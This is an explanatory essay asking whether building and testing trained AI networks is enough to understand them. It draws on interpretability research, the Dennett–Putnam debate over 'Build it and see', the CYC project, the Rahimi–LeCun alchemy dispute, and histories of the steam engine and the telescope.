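# Whether building and testing AI systems is enough to understand them

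## What it means to understand a system that was trained

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots and image generators, are trained networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted using data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Developers make them largely by trial and error, training a system, testing it and keeping the changes that improved the results, often without being able to say why they helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, says that almost a billion people now use such systems and describes their inner workings as "poorly understood". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that outsiders tend to be alarmed when they learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Axios'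 *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that leading developers have created divisions to interpret systems they had already released.

Can developers understand trained AI systems just by building and testing more of them, or do they also need a theory? A theory here means a set of general principles from which someone can derive how a system will behave before observing it, as astronomers derive the date of an eclipse. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the experimental approach its maxim, "Build it and see". Whether that is good advice depends on what counts as understanding and on what is hard to understand about a trained network.

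### How a network is trained

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients. The architecture is a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, usually in layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights before passing the results on. The data are the examples. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network predicts those examples. The learning rule determines how each weight changes so that the loss falls. In symbols, the usual rule is

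θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. The weights start out random.

A network with one weight can show how the rule works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight w, and the data consist of one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6. The loss is the square of the error, and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the error is 4 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the rule raises w by 0.8, to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After enough steps w settles very close to 3, a value that comes from the example and the rule rather than from a programmer.

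Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, apply the same idea to enormous quantities of text, training the network to predict the next fragment of a word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this first stage, pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights further with selected examples and with rewards for outputs they prefer. They typically alternate between these adjustments and tests until the results meet the specification. They can complete this process successfully without investigating what the new weights do.

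### Why reading the weights is not enough

If a network has only one weight, and that weight is three, reading it tells you everything the network does, which is multiply its input by three. Large networks have up to trillions of weights, and their makers can read those too. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value at every step of training, which is more than most sciences can hope to measure. They think large networks are hard to understand mainly because their ingredients interact in complex ways that nobody can yet follow, rather than because anything is hidden, as the phrase "black box" suggests.

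A programmer decides what an ordinary program is for before writing it, and when it misbehaves she can look for the line responsible. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) observes that people can understand the code that trains a network in a similar way. A network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines to define, and teachers explain those lines to students without difficulty. But training produces millions of weights, and the paper says nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights and the arithmetic.

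Lillicrap and Kording base their explanation on compression. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for the board game Go, despite centuries of instruction books. Everyday knowledge is more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no shorter principle implies these facts. A network that handles such knowledge well has to store a great deal of it, so there may be no short description that captures what the network does. Lillicrap and Kording allow that somebody may find a useful intermediate language for describing trained networks. In the meantime, they recommend treating knowledge of the architecture, the loss and the learning rule as a real kind of understanding, because it lets people predict the effect of some changes and make new systems.

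A recent experiment compared a designed network with a trained one. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote out the weights of a small network that plays a version of Breakout, a video game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. Astra worked from a description of the game and its source code, without any training. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights differ from zero. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Two language models were given the weights and the rules of the game and told not to run the network. Each translated the network into an ordinary program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. A trained network of the same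 shape uses nearly all of its weights, most of them tiny, and no such plan is apparent in them.

The same researchers then tried handwritten digits, which no short list of rules can classify. Astra's designed networks classified about 50% of the test images correctly. The same architecture reached about 97% when trained, and even a crude method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit reached 82%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the work was done in three days, on very small networks with a handful of runs per task, and nobody has independently reviewed the code. The pattern still fits what one would expect from Lillicrap and Kording. People resort to training mostly for tasks they cannot write a program for, and those are the tasks for which the trained weights are least likely to contain a readable plan.

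### Four abilities

A mechanism consists of the parts and steps inside a system that produce a given behaviour. In the Breakout network, these are the six units and the layer that moves the paddle. A behavioural test uses only a system's inputs and outputs, for instance by letting the network play a thousand games and recording the scores. Someone could run that test for a year without discovering that the network ignores the bricks, but could discover it in minutes by reading the weights. With a trained network, reading the weights to find this may take months.

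"Understanding" covers several things that a person can have separately, and it is easier to argue about them one at a time. Someone who understands a system well can

- predict what it will do in cases that nobody has tested,
- change its behaviour as intended,
- explain its behaviour by its causes, and
- say where it will fail.

A cook who has always worked at the seaside boils his eggs for seven minutes and gets the result he wants every time. By any behavioural test in his own kitchen, he is an expert. Then he takes a job at a mountain hotel at 3,000 metres, and his eggs come out runny. He turns up the flame, but this doesn't help because boiling water does not get any hotter. Air pressure is lower at that height, so water boils at about 90 °C instead of 100 °C and the eggs cook more slowly. A colleague who knew this could have warned him before he left, and told him that a pressure cooker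 would help and that frying would give him less trouble.

After a week of spoiled breakfasts, the cook settles on a longer cooking time, and the eggs are fine again. He can again get the result he wants and predict how tomorrow's egg will turn out. He still cannot explain what went wrong, and if he moves to a hotel 1,000 metres higher, he will have to start again. Trial and error gave him some of the abilities, but only for the places where he had done it.

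### Seeing the consequences, or having the skill

Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities counts as understanding. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment in physics and chemistry. It would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its answers. The philosopher Carl Hempel had dismissed this further understanding as psychological, a feeling that accompanies good explanations but adds nothing to them. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks gave a more precise account, in which people can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

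The cook's colleague meets this standard because she can see that beans will take longer too without computing the cooking time. The standard also explains why a complete print-out of a network's weights is unsatisfying. Anyone with the weights and a fast enough computer can calculate exactly what the network will output for any input. But nobody can look at the weights of a large network and see, even roughly, what follows without doing the calculation, as De Regt and Dieks's standard requires.

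Their criterion can be checked from results, which is why Krenn and colleagues adopt it. Suppose a computer finds the best battery material ever made. If chemists can only manufacture that material, they have made a discovery. They have understood something if they can also use the underlying idea in other materials without a computer's help. Awkwardly, intelligibility depends on who is looking, so a true theory could be unintelligible to everyone alive.

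Stuart defends a rival view, based on skill, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*. He argues that a person has pragmatic understanding of a system when she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her purposes, and deserves credit for having acquired them. The credit requirement separates skill from mere ability. Good eyesight is an ability that doesn't add to anyone's understanding. A radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-rays, however, understands something even if she cannot spell out her method. A skilled person doesn't need a correct theory either. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, could still control and measure combustion, so Stuart says they understood it in this practical sense. He also argues that explanation itself often rests on skill, since a person who recites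 a correct explanation but cannot draw inferences from it has not grasped it.

On this account, an engineer who has trained hundreds of networks and knows which adjustment usually fixes a failing run understands them. That seems like a reasonable measure of understanding, though a limited one.

Her skill covers the second ability, changing behaviour as intended, and a good part of prediction. Stuart grades skills partly by how well they survive a change of surroundings, and the cook failed when her surroundings changed. Acquiring a skill in one range of conditions does not reveal where that range ends. So even if practical understanding counts as understanding, it may not include the fourth ability, saying where the system will fail.

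### Performance in place of explanation

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar line between standards of work. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses "epistemic rigor" for the standards that produce scientific knowledge: results that others can reproduce, predictions, and explanations of how and why things happen. "Operational rigor" covers the standards that make a system perform reliably in use, such as thorough testing and the monitoring of failures. (He also discusses conceptual rigor, the clear use of terms like "intelligence".)

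Every engineering field needs operational rigor. Aircraft makers test their aircraft exhaustively, but they do so within the limits that a well-understood theory already sets on how an aircraft can behave. Medicine often relies on a partial account of why a treatment works. In AI, Nguyen argues, operational rigor "is not derived from prior understanding; it substitutes for it". This is possible because, unusually, developers can also use the score that measures how good a system is as the target for the next round of improvement, so the systems get better whether or not anybody finds out why.

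This claim describes what developers rely on and does not imply that reliable performance amounts to an explanation. Nguyen regards the present imbalance as a historical accident. Earlier AI programs that followed explicit rules were easy to trace step by step, though they broke down outside narrow settings. He also expects the substitute to fall short for alignment in particular, the effort to make systems act on the values their designers intend. Alignment concerns what a system must never do, including in untested situations, and high test scores are weak evidence of how it will behave in those.

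### A strong thesis and a weak one

The advice to build and see tends to cover two different claims. The strong thesis is that building and testing are enough on their own, and that people who keep at it long enough will gain all four abilities without needing theory. The weak thesis is that building and testing are necessary for understanding, or at least the best way to start, but that they must lead to something further.

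Simon and colleagues support the weak thesis. They concede that developers still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and they want theorists to embrace experiments. But they expect the experiments to lead to a mathematical theory of training that makes quantitative predictions from first principles and has explicit limits on where it applies. They do not expect this theory to describe everything a network has stored, so the doubt that Lillicrap and Kording raise remains. People could develop a good theory of how networks learn and still have no short account of what a particular network does with a particular question, in which case both theses would be too hopeful about how well we can understand trained networks.

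The plausibility of the strong thesis also depends on what counts as testing. If only behavioural tests count, the thesis makes the ambitious claim that a long enough record of inputs and outputs will reveal causes and limits. If testing includes experiments that train many variants of a network, or that open one up and alter its parts, the thesis becomes far more plausible, but testing becomes harder to distinguish from theorising. Suppose the cook boils eggs at ten different altitudes, draws a curve through the cooking times and reads off the time for an eleventh. He has only tried things and recorded the results, yet the curve is a general rule that predicts a case he has not tried, without any reference to air pressure.

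## Dennett's "Build it and see" and the arguments around it

The phrase "Build it and see" comes from a dispute between the philosophers Hilary Putnam of Harvard and Daniel Dennett of Tufts over whether artificial intelligence had taught anyone anything about the human mind. Putnam contributed a sceptical essay to a 1988 issue on AI of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, and Dennett replied in the same issue. Most of the programs they discussed consisted of rules and facts entered by hand, which affects how well the advice applies to trained networks.

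### Putnam's doubts

In *Much Ado About Not Very Much* (1988), Putnam asked whether AI had shown anything important about how people think, and was inclined to say no. He recalled a symposium where a famous researcher announced that machines could now understand children's stories. Putnam knew the program, and when he pointed out that somebody had to revise it for each new story, the researcher quickly dropped the subject.

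Putnam's pessimism about future progress in AI started from evolution, which the biologist François Jacob had compared to a tinker who tries out spare parts and keeps whatever happens to work. If natural intelligence arose this way, it may consist of billions of separate bits of tinkering. Putnam thought AI researchers had wavered between hoping for a "Master Program" and accepting that intelligence is "one damned thing after another". If there is no Master Program, researchers could have an astronomical number of things to reproduce and may never get very far.

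Putnam also saw little sign of a Master Program. Logicians have good rules for deduction, but nobody has found such rules for induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As far as anyone knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. We still shouldn't predict that an Inuit speaker from Alaska will lose the language on walking in, because people don't lose languages by entering buildings. But a program needs to get that background knowledge from somewhere, along with countless other facts like it.

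Putnam described two ways to give a machine the knowledge it needs. Programmers could write everything down, which would take generations, if they could do it at all, and would probably produce a gigantic and unimaginative expert system (a program that answers questions from a store of specialist knowledge). Or they could build a machine that learned from people, as a child does. He thought only the second project deserved the name "artificial intelligence", and he knew of nobody with an interesting idea about how the learning would work. Developers of large language models have since taken something like the second approach, although their models learn mostly from stored text rather than by growing up among people.

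### The mind as a gadget

Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), thought that Putnam had overlooked a possibility, and he introduced it with a debate held at Tufts in March 1978. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked AI, and the AI researchers Roger Schank and Terry Winograd defended it. Schank was writing programs to follow ordinary language, which meant storing a great deal of the trivia that people rely on in conversation. His critics began by arguing that this was a conceptual mistake. By the end, Chomsky had conceded that people might understand conversation through hundreds or thousands of makeshift devices working together, but he said that psychology would then not be "interesting". For it to be interesting, he said, it would need either a few deep laws, like physics, or no laws at all, in which case novelists would be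 the best people to study it.

Marvin Minsky, the founder of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, answered with a third interesting possibility, that psychology could turn out to be like engineering. Dennett agreed and suggested thinking of the mind as a gadget. Deep mathematical laws may not govern a gadget, but people can still analyse it by asking what each part is for, what resources it uses, and where its designer took a shortcut. The mind's designer is natural selection, and the way to study its work is reverse engineering.

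Dennett accused Putnam of assuming that a mind with "no Master Program" must be hopelessly disordered. Putnam replied in an endnote that a design can go through an astronomical number of modifications and still have a hierarchy and general principles. He added that if the mind looked chaotic when modelled as a computer, that would only show that computers were a poor way to describe the brain. The two seem closer here than their tone suggests, since both allowed that a mind produced by tinkering could have some order. They disagreed about whether writing programs is a good way to find that order.

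### Thought experiments that have to run

Dennett compared AI programs to thought experiments, since most such programs explore how something might be done. But a philosopher can leave the awkward steps vague, while a programmer has to specify enough for the computer to run the program within limits of time and memory. Dennett considered it a great advantage that AI researchers are disappointed by their results all the time, since philosophers very rarely are by their own thought experiments.

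One design Dennett discussed stores knowledge as statements in logic and uses an "inference engine" to deduce what to do. Suppose a robot built this way learns that it is approaching the edge of a cliff. Before it goes over, it has to call up the relevant facts about cliffs, gravity, damage and brakes, and deduce that it should stop. In practice, the hard part is finding those few facts quickly enough among everything the robot has stored. Dennett credited AI with discovering this difficulty, which researchers call the frame problem. He thought philosophers since Plato had missed it because they cared about whether knowledge was certain, and hardly at all about how quickly anyone could use it.

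Six years earlier, in an essay for Boston Review, Dennett gave a more everyday example. If you hear that Smith ate the last piece of cake, you know that Jones didn't eat it. No programmer would think of writing this down until a program failed without it. Shalizi, reviewing Dennett's collected essays in *An Attempt to Introduce the Experimental Method of Reasoning into Moral Subjects* (1998), argued more generally that people are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless something constantly checks them. Logic, experiment and construction are all such checks, and AI made construction available for the first time to people thinking about the mind.

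Dennett's maxim is about ideas that look hopeless. He wrote that one cannot tell whether they really are hopeless without building the models and testing them, but immediately admitted that this was "not strictly true". Sometimes a critic has a sound a priori refutation, a proof by reasoning alone that the idea cannot work, and a builder who ignores it will fail. For example, nobody needs to test another method of squaring the circle with compass and straightedge, because mathematicians have proved that there isn't one. But a failure of imagination can feel just like a proof. Dennett wrote that philosophers traditionally deal with this by doing more a priori analysis, whereas "The AI researchers' answer is, Build it and see."

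Dennett was reporting other people's answer, though the essay leaves little doubt that he preferred it. He recommended it for a fairly narrow purpose, to test claims that something is impossible. He compared such claims to the notorious proofs that bumblebees cannot fly. Watching a bumblebee is enough to show that the proofs are wrong, but not to explain how bumblebees fly.

Putnam protested in another endnote that he had never claimed AI was impossible, and his text supports this. He wrote that researchers "may never get very far", and that they "probably" could not write down all of human background knowledge. This is a forecast about effort and reward. Building can test a forecast too, but someone must first decide to fund it, and a sceptic's estimate of the odds is a reasonable thing to consider in that decision.

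### What became of CYC

Dennett noticed that Putnam's first route, writing down all the background knowledge, was an almost perfect description of CYC, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Dennett reported that most of the leading figures in AI shared Putnam's low opinion of it, and that it would take an estimated person-centuries of work. But Lenat already had funding, so Dennett concluded, "we shall see".

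*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) describes the original 1984 plan. In ten years, Lenat's team would encode the knowledge in 400 sample articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with everything readers must already know to follow them. Lenat (1995) gave examples of this background knowledge: you have to be awake to eat, and dividing a lump of peanut butter gives you two smaller lumps, but sawing through a table does not give you two smaller tables. The team planned on the order of 100 million such statements, according to *Cyc*, an article reviewing the first five years.

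Liu (2025) reports in *Obituary for Cyc* that Lenat's team eventually wrote about 30 million assertions for the program. The work took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough common sense, it would begin to learn for itself by reading. Liu concludes that this never happened and that the project failed.

Davis found that AI researchers in 2016 also generally regarded CYC as "a very elaborate failure". But he did not think anyone had properly established this. Customers had kept paying for thirty years, so they must have been reasonably satisfied. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one commercial use, in which CYC flagged a possible case of insider dealing. It had learned from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each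 other.

Davis explains why CYC was so hard to evaluate. Anyone can score a translation program on its translations, but CYC had no particular task. People had written its statements by hand, so nearly all of them were presumably true, and checking them would prove little. It mattered more how much common sense CYC still lacked, but nobody knows how much common sense there is. Outsiders found the system hard to use and even harder to inspect, and the team had published surprisingly few examples of what it could do.

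Thirty years of building therefore settled less than "we shall see" had suggested. A success can quickly show that something is possible, but a disappointing result is much harder to interpret. Davis lists several reasons why CYC might miss an inference: it might lack a fact, its reasoning methods might be too weak or too slow, or it might choose a wrong answer over the right one. These faults need different repairs, and none of them by itself shows that writing down common sense is a bad idea, so a builder can always say that the system isn't finished.

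Lenat was still defending the idea in the last months of his life, when he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). They argued that a system like CYC can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact it used, whereas language models are unpredictable and nobody can interpret their results. They proposed combining the two. People could follow the reasoning behind CYC's answers but had trouble showing that the system was any good. Developers of trained networks can usually show that a system performs well but have trouble following how it reaches its answers.

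### Whether it works and how it works

"Build it and see" is a way to find out whether an idea works. People who want to understand a trained network usually want to know how it works, which a successful test doesn't show. In 1988 it was easy to confuse the two questions, because builders tested programs they had designed themselves, so if a program worked, they already knew roughly how.

In their 1975 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, called every new program an experiment that puts a question to nature. They said such experiments take little work because programs are not black boxes. People designed them and can look inside. If a program that searches for mathematical proofs gets lost among too many possibilities, its makers don't need to build 100 copies and collect statistics. They can run it a few times, read the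 code in the light of what happened, find the flaw and move on to the next attempt.

On this account, the experiment consists of both running the program and reading it. Someone who trains a network can still run it, but reading it is much harder, for the reasons that Lillicrap and Kording gave. Developers therefore often resort to the large numbers of trials that Newell and Simon thought unnecessary.

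Newell and Simon also wanted their experiments to lead to short, general laws, not just working programs. One of their models for such a law was the germ theory of disease, which tells doctors what kind of cause to look for even though many diseases have other causes. Their own candidate was the physical symbol system hypothesis, which states that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. By "necessary" they meant that any generally intelligent system would turn out, on analysis, to be a machine of this kind. Experience with programs could count for or against the hypothesis, but no list of successful programs would amount to it. Their practice was closer to the weak thesis, which holds that building has to lead to something further, than to the strong one.

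What people are trying to understand has also changed. Putnam and Dennett were arguing about the human mind, and programs interested them as possible models of it. Even a program that worked might be a poor model. Shalizi recalls Dennett's term "cognitive wheels" for mechanisms that do the same job as a human ability in a thoroughly unbiological way, as wheels do the job of legs. Such mechanisms can be excellent engineering and still be very dubious science, since a physiologist won't learn much about legs by studying wheels. But in 1988 the people who built these mechanisms understood how they worked, whereas people now study trained networks to find out how the networks themselves work.

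Dennett wrote about the ancestors of today's networks, then called connectionist models. Philosophers had argued about them for years without being able to picture them in detail. Dennett had been vaguely hopeful, while Fodor was sure they were doomed. Dennett wrote that now that people were building them, everyone could find out whose hunches were correct. Networks built since then can clearly do useful work with language, contrary to the sceptics' hunches, but how they do it remains an open question.

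### A plaid made of random dots

In his Boston Review essay, Dennett describes a simple program that surprised the people running it. He and some friends were playing with a colour display at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They assigned a colour to each digit from zero to nine, and the program used the computer's random number generator to spray coloured dots over a large screen. They expected confetti that would blur into an even beige as the dots accumulated. The first few hundred dots looked normal, but then a sort of plaid began to appear, and it became sharper as thousands more dots arrived.

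The numbers evidently weren't random. Sevens, which were red, came up too often in some regions of the screen. Dennett concluded that either the random number generator or the way he and his friends were using it was seriously flawed, and he didn't pursue the matter further.

A toy version shows why it can be hard to decide between the two. Suppose a generator starts at 0, adds 3 each time and keeps only the last digit. It produces 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, and then repeats. Every digit comes up equally often, so the generator passes the most obvious test of fairness. A program then takes the numbers in pairs, using the first to choose a column on the screen and the second to choose a colour. The pairs are 0 and 3, 6 and 9, 2 and 5, 8 and 1, and 4 and 7. Colour 7 therefore appears only in column 4, and the screen fills with stripes. You could blame the generator, because each number determines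 the next, or the program, because it relies on neighbouring numbers being independent and nobody checked that they were.

The friends at MIT would have needed a new experiment to explain the stripes, since looking at them for longer would not help. They could have fed the same display with numbers from another source to see whether the plaid went away. They could also have counted how often each pair of neighbouring digits occurred. In the toy case this would have revealed the cause, since only 10 of the 100 possible pairs ever occur. But to think of either experiment, they would have needed a guess about the cause.

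The dots are a good example of why building things is useful. Nobody in the room had predicted the plaid, and they would probably have missed it in a printed list of digits. But in terms of the four abilities, running the program only revealed a failure. It did not explain the failure, even though the program was simple and they had just written it themselves.

### Reading too much into behaviour

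Later in the same essay, Dennett warned that computer simulations can be very misleading. People are tempted to read more into a system's behaviour than they should, and to think it more robust than it is. Speed adds to the temptation, because most AI programs, he wrote, look like absurd contraptions when someone studies them step by step but can show a grace that seems quite natural at full speed.

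His example of a "virtual" hole in a wall shows how this can happen. Two children in neighbouring rooms want to play on a seesaw, but nobody can cut through the wall between them. So an engineer gives each child half a plank, with a motor that copies the movements of the other half. The children can now play exactly as if one plank ran through a hole. But no light or water will pass through this hole. Someone who tested it only by seesawing, however many times, would be wrong about what else it could do.

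The names builders give their programs can mislead people in the same way. In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may persuade a lot of people, himself included, that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood anything. He also made fun of the name of the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell, Simon and a colleague, which he thought should have been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Putnam's famous researcher, whose machine supposedly understood children's stories, had made much the same mistake.

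McDermott's cure depends on being able to read the program. Once the flattering name is gone, a sceptical reader can work out from the code what the procedure does. If someone claims that a trained network understands stories, there is no procedure to rename, so a sceptic has to test the network on more stories or try to find out what is going on inside it.

### Knowing what you have made

"Build it and see" rests on an older idea, that people understand best what they have made. In 1710 the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that the true and the made are interchangeable, so only the maker of a thing can fully know it. He held that people can fully know mathematics, because they construct it, but that only God can fully know nature. A more famous version of the idea, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," was on the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard when he died in 1988.

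Feynman's sentence implies that understanding something requires being able to create it. People sometimes quote it as though it meant that anyone who creates a thing understands it, but a person can create something without understanding it, as parents do when they have a child. Under Vico's stronger principle, making something does bring knowledge of it, but only if the maker puts it together deliberately, as a geometer constructs a figure.

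In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave a more practical reason for building. He imagined small carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the cart turns away from the light. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. An observer who didn't know about the wires might say the first cart was afraid of the lamp and the second was attacking it, and might imagine something complicated inside to explain this. Braitenberg called the general lesson the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is fairly easy to invent a machine that behaves in a certain way, and much harder to work out what is inside a machine from its behaviour.

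This is a good argument for building as long as the builder connects the wires. But when developers train a network, they choose the ingredients and the learning rule sets the weights. Training is more like Jacob's tinkering than like programming, because it keeps any small change that reduces the loss, whether or not the result is tidy. To learn how the network works, its developers have to analyze it like everybody else, which is harder than building it.

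Two other language models could read the Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote out by hand, because it followed a plan that was visible in the weights. This suggests that the maker's advantage may come less from making something than from having a plan of it that people can read. The two are easy to confuse because usually only the maker has the plan. Training, however, produces a network without anyone drawing up a plan.

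Programmers did not always understand the programs they wrote by hand, though. Before CYC, Lenat had become well known for AM, a 1976 program that proposed mathematical concepts and appeared to rediscover prime numbers. He had written all of it, and he credited its success to its several hundred rules of thumb. In 1984, after he had built a second program, EURISKO, and critics had questioned his account of AM, he and John Seely Brown published *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, which gave much of the credit to Lisp, the programming language in which AM expressed its concepts. Small changes to a short piece of Lisp often produce another meaningful mathematical function, so AM was almost bound to find interesting ones. Lenat had learned this partly by making small changes to the rules of thumb themselves, which mostly produced nonsense.

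Developers who train networks are in a similar position, except that they have no program to reread. They have part of what Vico promised because they know the ingredients they chose, and Lillicrap and Kording were right to count this as a kind of understanding. They can also change one ingredient, train the network again and compare the results, as Lenat did in effect when he moved his method to a new subject. But this mainly tells them how such networks form. It explains why a particular network gave a particular answer only if somebody can trace the answer back to the ingredients.

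## Technologies that worked before they were explained

People have often made things that worked before anyone could explain them, and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether this should reassure them. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading conference in the field, for an influential paper from ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. His complaint, as *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* summarises it, was that researchers were relying on more and more tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly. One of these was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. Recht (2017) admitted in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that he and Rahimi didn't understand it, though it worked "amazingly well in practice".

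Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theories that explain them, as with the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he wrote, and won't take on a complicated one until it has practical importance. He also considered the complaint dangerous. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they often worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a solution. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* answered that it makes sense to start where the light is good and work outwards if you are trying to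 understand the terrain rather than find your keys.

Rahimi wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn in small pieces what experts like LeCun had picked up by running more experiments than almost anyone else. He did not think this was a request for more mathematics, and wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "math for math's sake won't help." Recht also put experiments first in his addendum. He complained that too many researchers had come to treat experimenting as trying things until they work, or as beating benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

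Recht gave an example of what this can hide. Practitioners adjust a network's architecture until the usual learning rule can train it. If someone then switches to a rule that reduces errors on the training examples faster, the network may do worse on new examples. Anyone who only compared the scores might conclude that the usual rule is especially good at learning, but Recht argued that people had selected the networks to suit it.

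The addendum also corrected a mistake in the talk, which had cited a failed training run as evidence that the methods were fragile. The run had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague pointed out that the software had rounded one setting of the learning rule from 0.999 to 1, which caused a division by zero, and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary bug.

In an abstract for a 2019 workshop, included in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), LeCun called trial and error a legitimate method, "albeit an inefficient one", but said that researchers also needed the equivalent of thermodynamics for learning. So both sides accepted the weak thesis, that building has to lead to something further. But if LeCun is right about the history, developers might reasonably keep building and expect the theory to follow.

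### Steam engines

LeCun compared Rahimi's complaint to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine by 1712. Carnot, a French military engineer, published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave it roughly its modern form in about 1850. LeCun is right that the engine came before the theory, by more than a century.

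Builders improved the steam engine during that time. In the 1760s Watt repaired a model of Newcomen's engine and measured how much steam it used. Each stroke took several times the steam needed to fill the cylinder, because it had to reheat metal that the previous stroke had cooled. Watt added a separate vessel where the steam could condense while the cylinder stayed hot, and his engines burned far less coal. He succeeded without a general theory, but his method was also very close to what Rahimi was asking for, because he did a simple experiment to find out where the heat was going and then changed the design.

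Carnot wanted to know whether there was any limit to the work an engine could get from a given amount of heat. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. Suppose someone had a better engine that ran between the same two temperatures. It could drive the ideal engine in reverse, which would put all the heat back where it came from, and there would still be work left over. The pair would be a perpetual motion machine, so the better engine cannot exist. Carnot believed, wrongly, that heat was an indestructible fluid, and Clausius had to repair the argument, but the conclusion survived. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

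1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the steam is at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and the condenser at 40 °C (313 degrees), the limit is about 16%. With steam at 200 °C it rises to about 34%.

Building more engines probably could not have revealed this limit. Even if a thousand engines had all fallen short of 16%, builders could not have ruled out that a better design would exceed it. The formula also applies to engines that use air or alcohol vapour instead of steam, so an inventor could learn from it that running the boiler at a higher temperature would raise the limit but changing the fluid would not. Of the four abilities, builders already had the ability to change an engine's behaviour as intended, and Carnot's theory added the ability to say where every possible engine would fail.

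### Telescopes

The telescope is a much weaker example. According to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics* (2019), LeCun told an audience that Galileo used the telescope long before scientists understood optics. But Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on a telescope in 1608, Galileo pointed one at the sky in 1609, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler published an explanation of how it worked in 1611. Kepler could do this quickly because he had already been studying how the eye forms images. He lacked the exact law of refraction, but with an approximation that works for small angles he described a different telescope with a wider field of view, which others then built.

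Spectacles would have been a better example for LeCun. Italian craftsmen were making them by about 1290, around 300 years before anyone could properly explain why they helped.

Kepler's theory did not explain the coloured fringes that early telescopes produced around bright objects. Makers found by experience that weaker lenses reduced the fringes but required a longer tube. By the 1670s Johannes Hevelius had built a telescope about 45 metres long, which hung from a mast and was barely usable. In 1672 Isaac Newton reported that the fringes occur because glass bends each colour by a different amount. He concluded that no arrangement of lenses could remove the fringes, and he had already made a telescope with a mirror to avoid them.

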